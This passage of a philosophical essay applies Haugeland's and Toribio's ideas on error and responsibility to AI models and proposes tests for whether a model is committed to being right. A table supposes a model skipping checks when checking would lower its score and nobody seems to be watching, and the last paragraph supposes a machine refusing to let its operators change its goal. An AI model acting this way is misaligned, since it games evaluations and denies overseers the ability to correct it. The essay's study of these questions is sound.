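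Toribio, who revises some of Haugeland's criticisms, offers a more helpful distinction. A system may malfunction. It may also work properly but misrepresent something without being responsible for the mistake, which Toribio calls *mindless misrepresentation*. Toribio calls a mistake a *cognitive error* only when the system is responsible for it. A drinks machine that accepts a metal disc is at most a case of mindless misrepresentation. If we added a part that reweighed each coin whenever the first reading was odd, the machine would make fewer mistakes but would be no more responsible for them.

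So good checking doesn't by itself show that a model is committed to being right. Researchers could test for this commitment by putting the model in situations where it would probably lead to different behaviour from a trained habit of checking.

| Situation | A trained habit of checking | Commitment to being right |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible result of a familiar kind | Checks again | Checks again |
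| A result that is impossible only under rules invented for this task | May let it pass | Checks again |
| Checking would lower its score, and nobody seems to be watching | Probably skips the check | Checks, or reports the problem |
| The impossible result survives every check | May repeat the check or hide the result | Questions the rule |

The test in the first row can't separate them, and it is the easiest kind to write. The third test is probably the most informative about risk, because it shows whether the model gives any weight to being right when being right would lower its score.

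Developers could train a model on all four kinds of situation until it passed every test. Haugeland might still say that the model doesn't care, and he might be right. But his argument would then be a hollow shell argument, and we could no longer use it to predict that the model's plans would fail.

It is also unclear whether we should want machines to meet the requirement in full. A 2023 essay in Epoché Magazine suggests that with enough time we might make computers give a damn, and expresses the hope that this would make them more responsible. But for Haugeland, taking responsibility includes being able to distinguish what one ought to do from what one is told to do. A machine that could do this might refuse to help with a crime, but it might also refuse to let its operators change its goal if it had decided that they were wrong.
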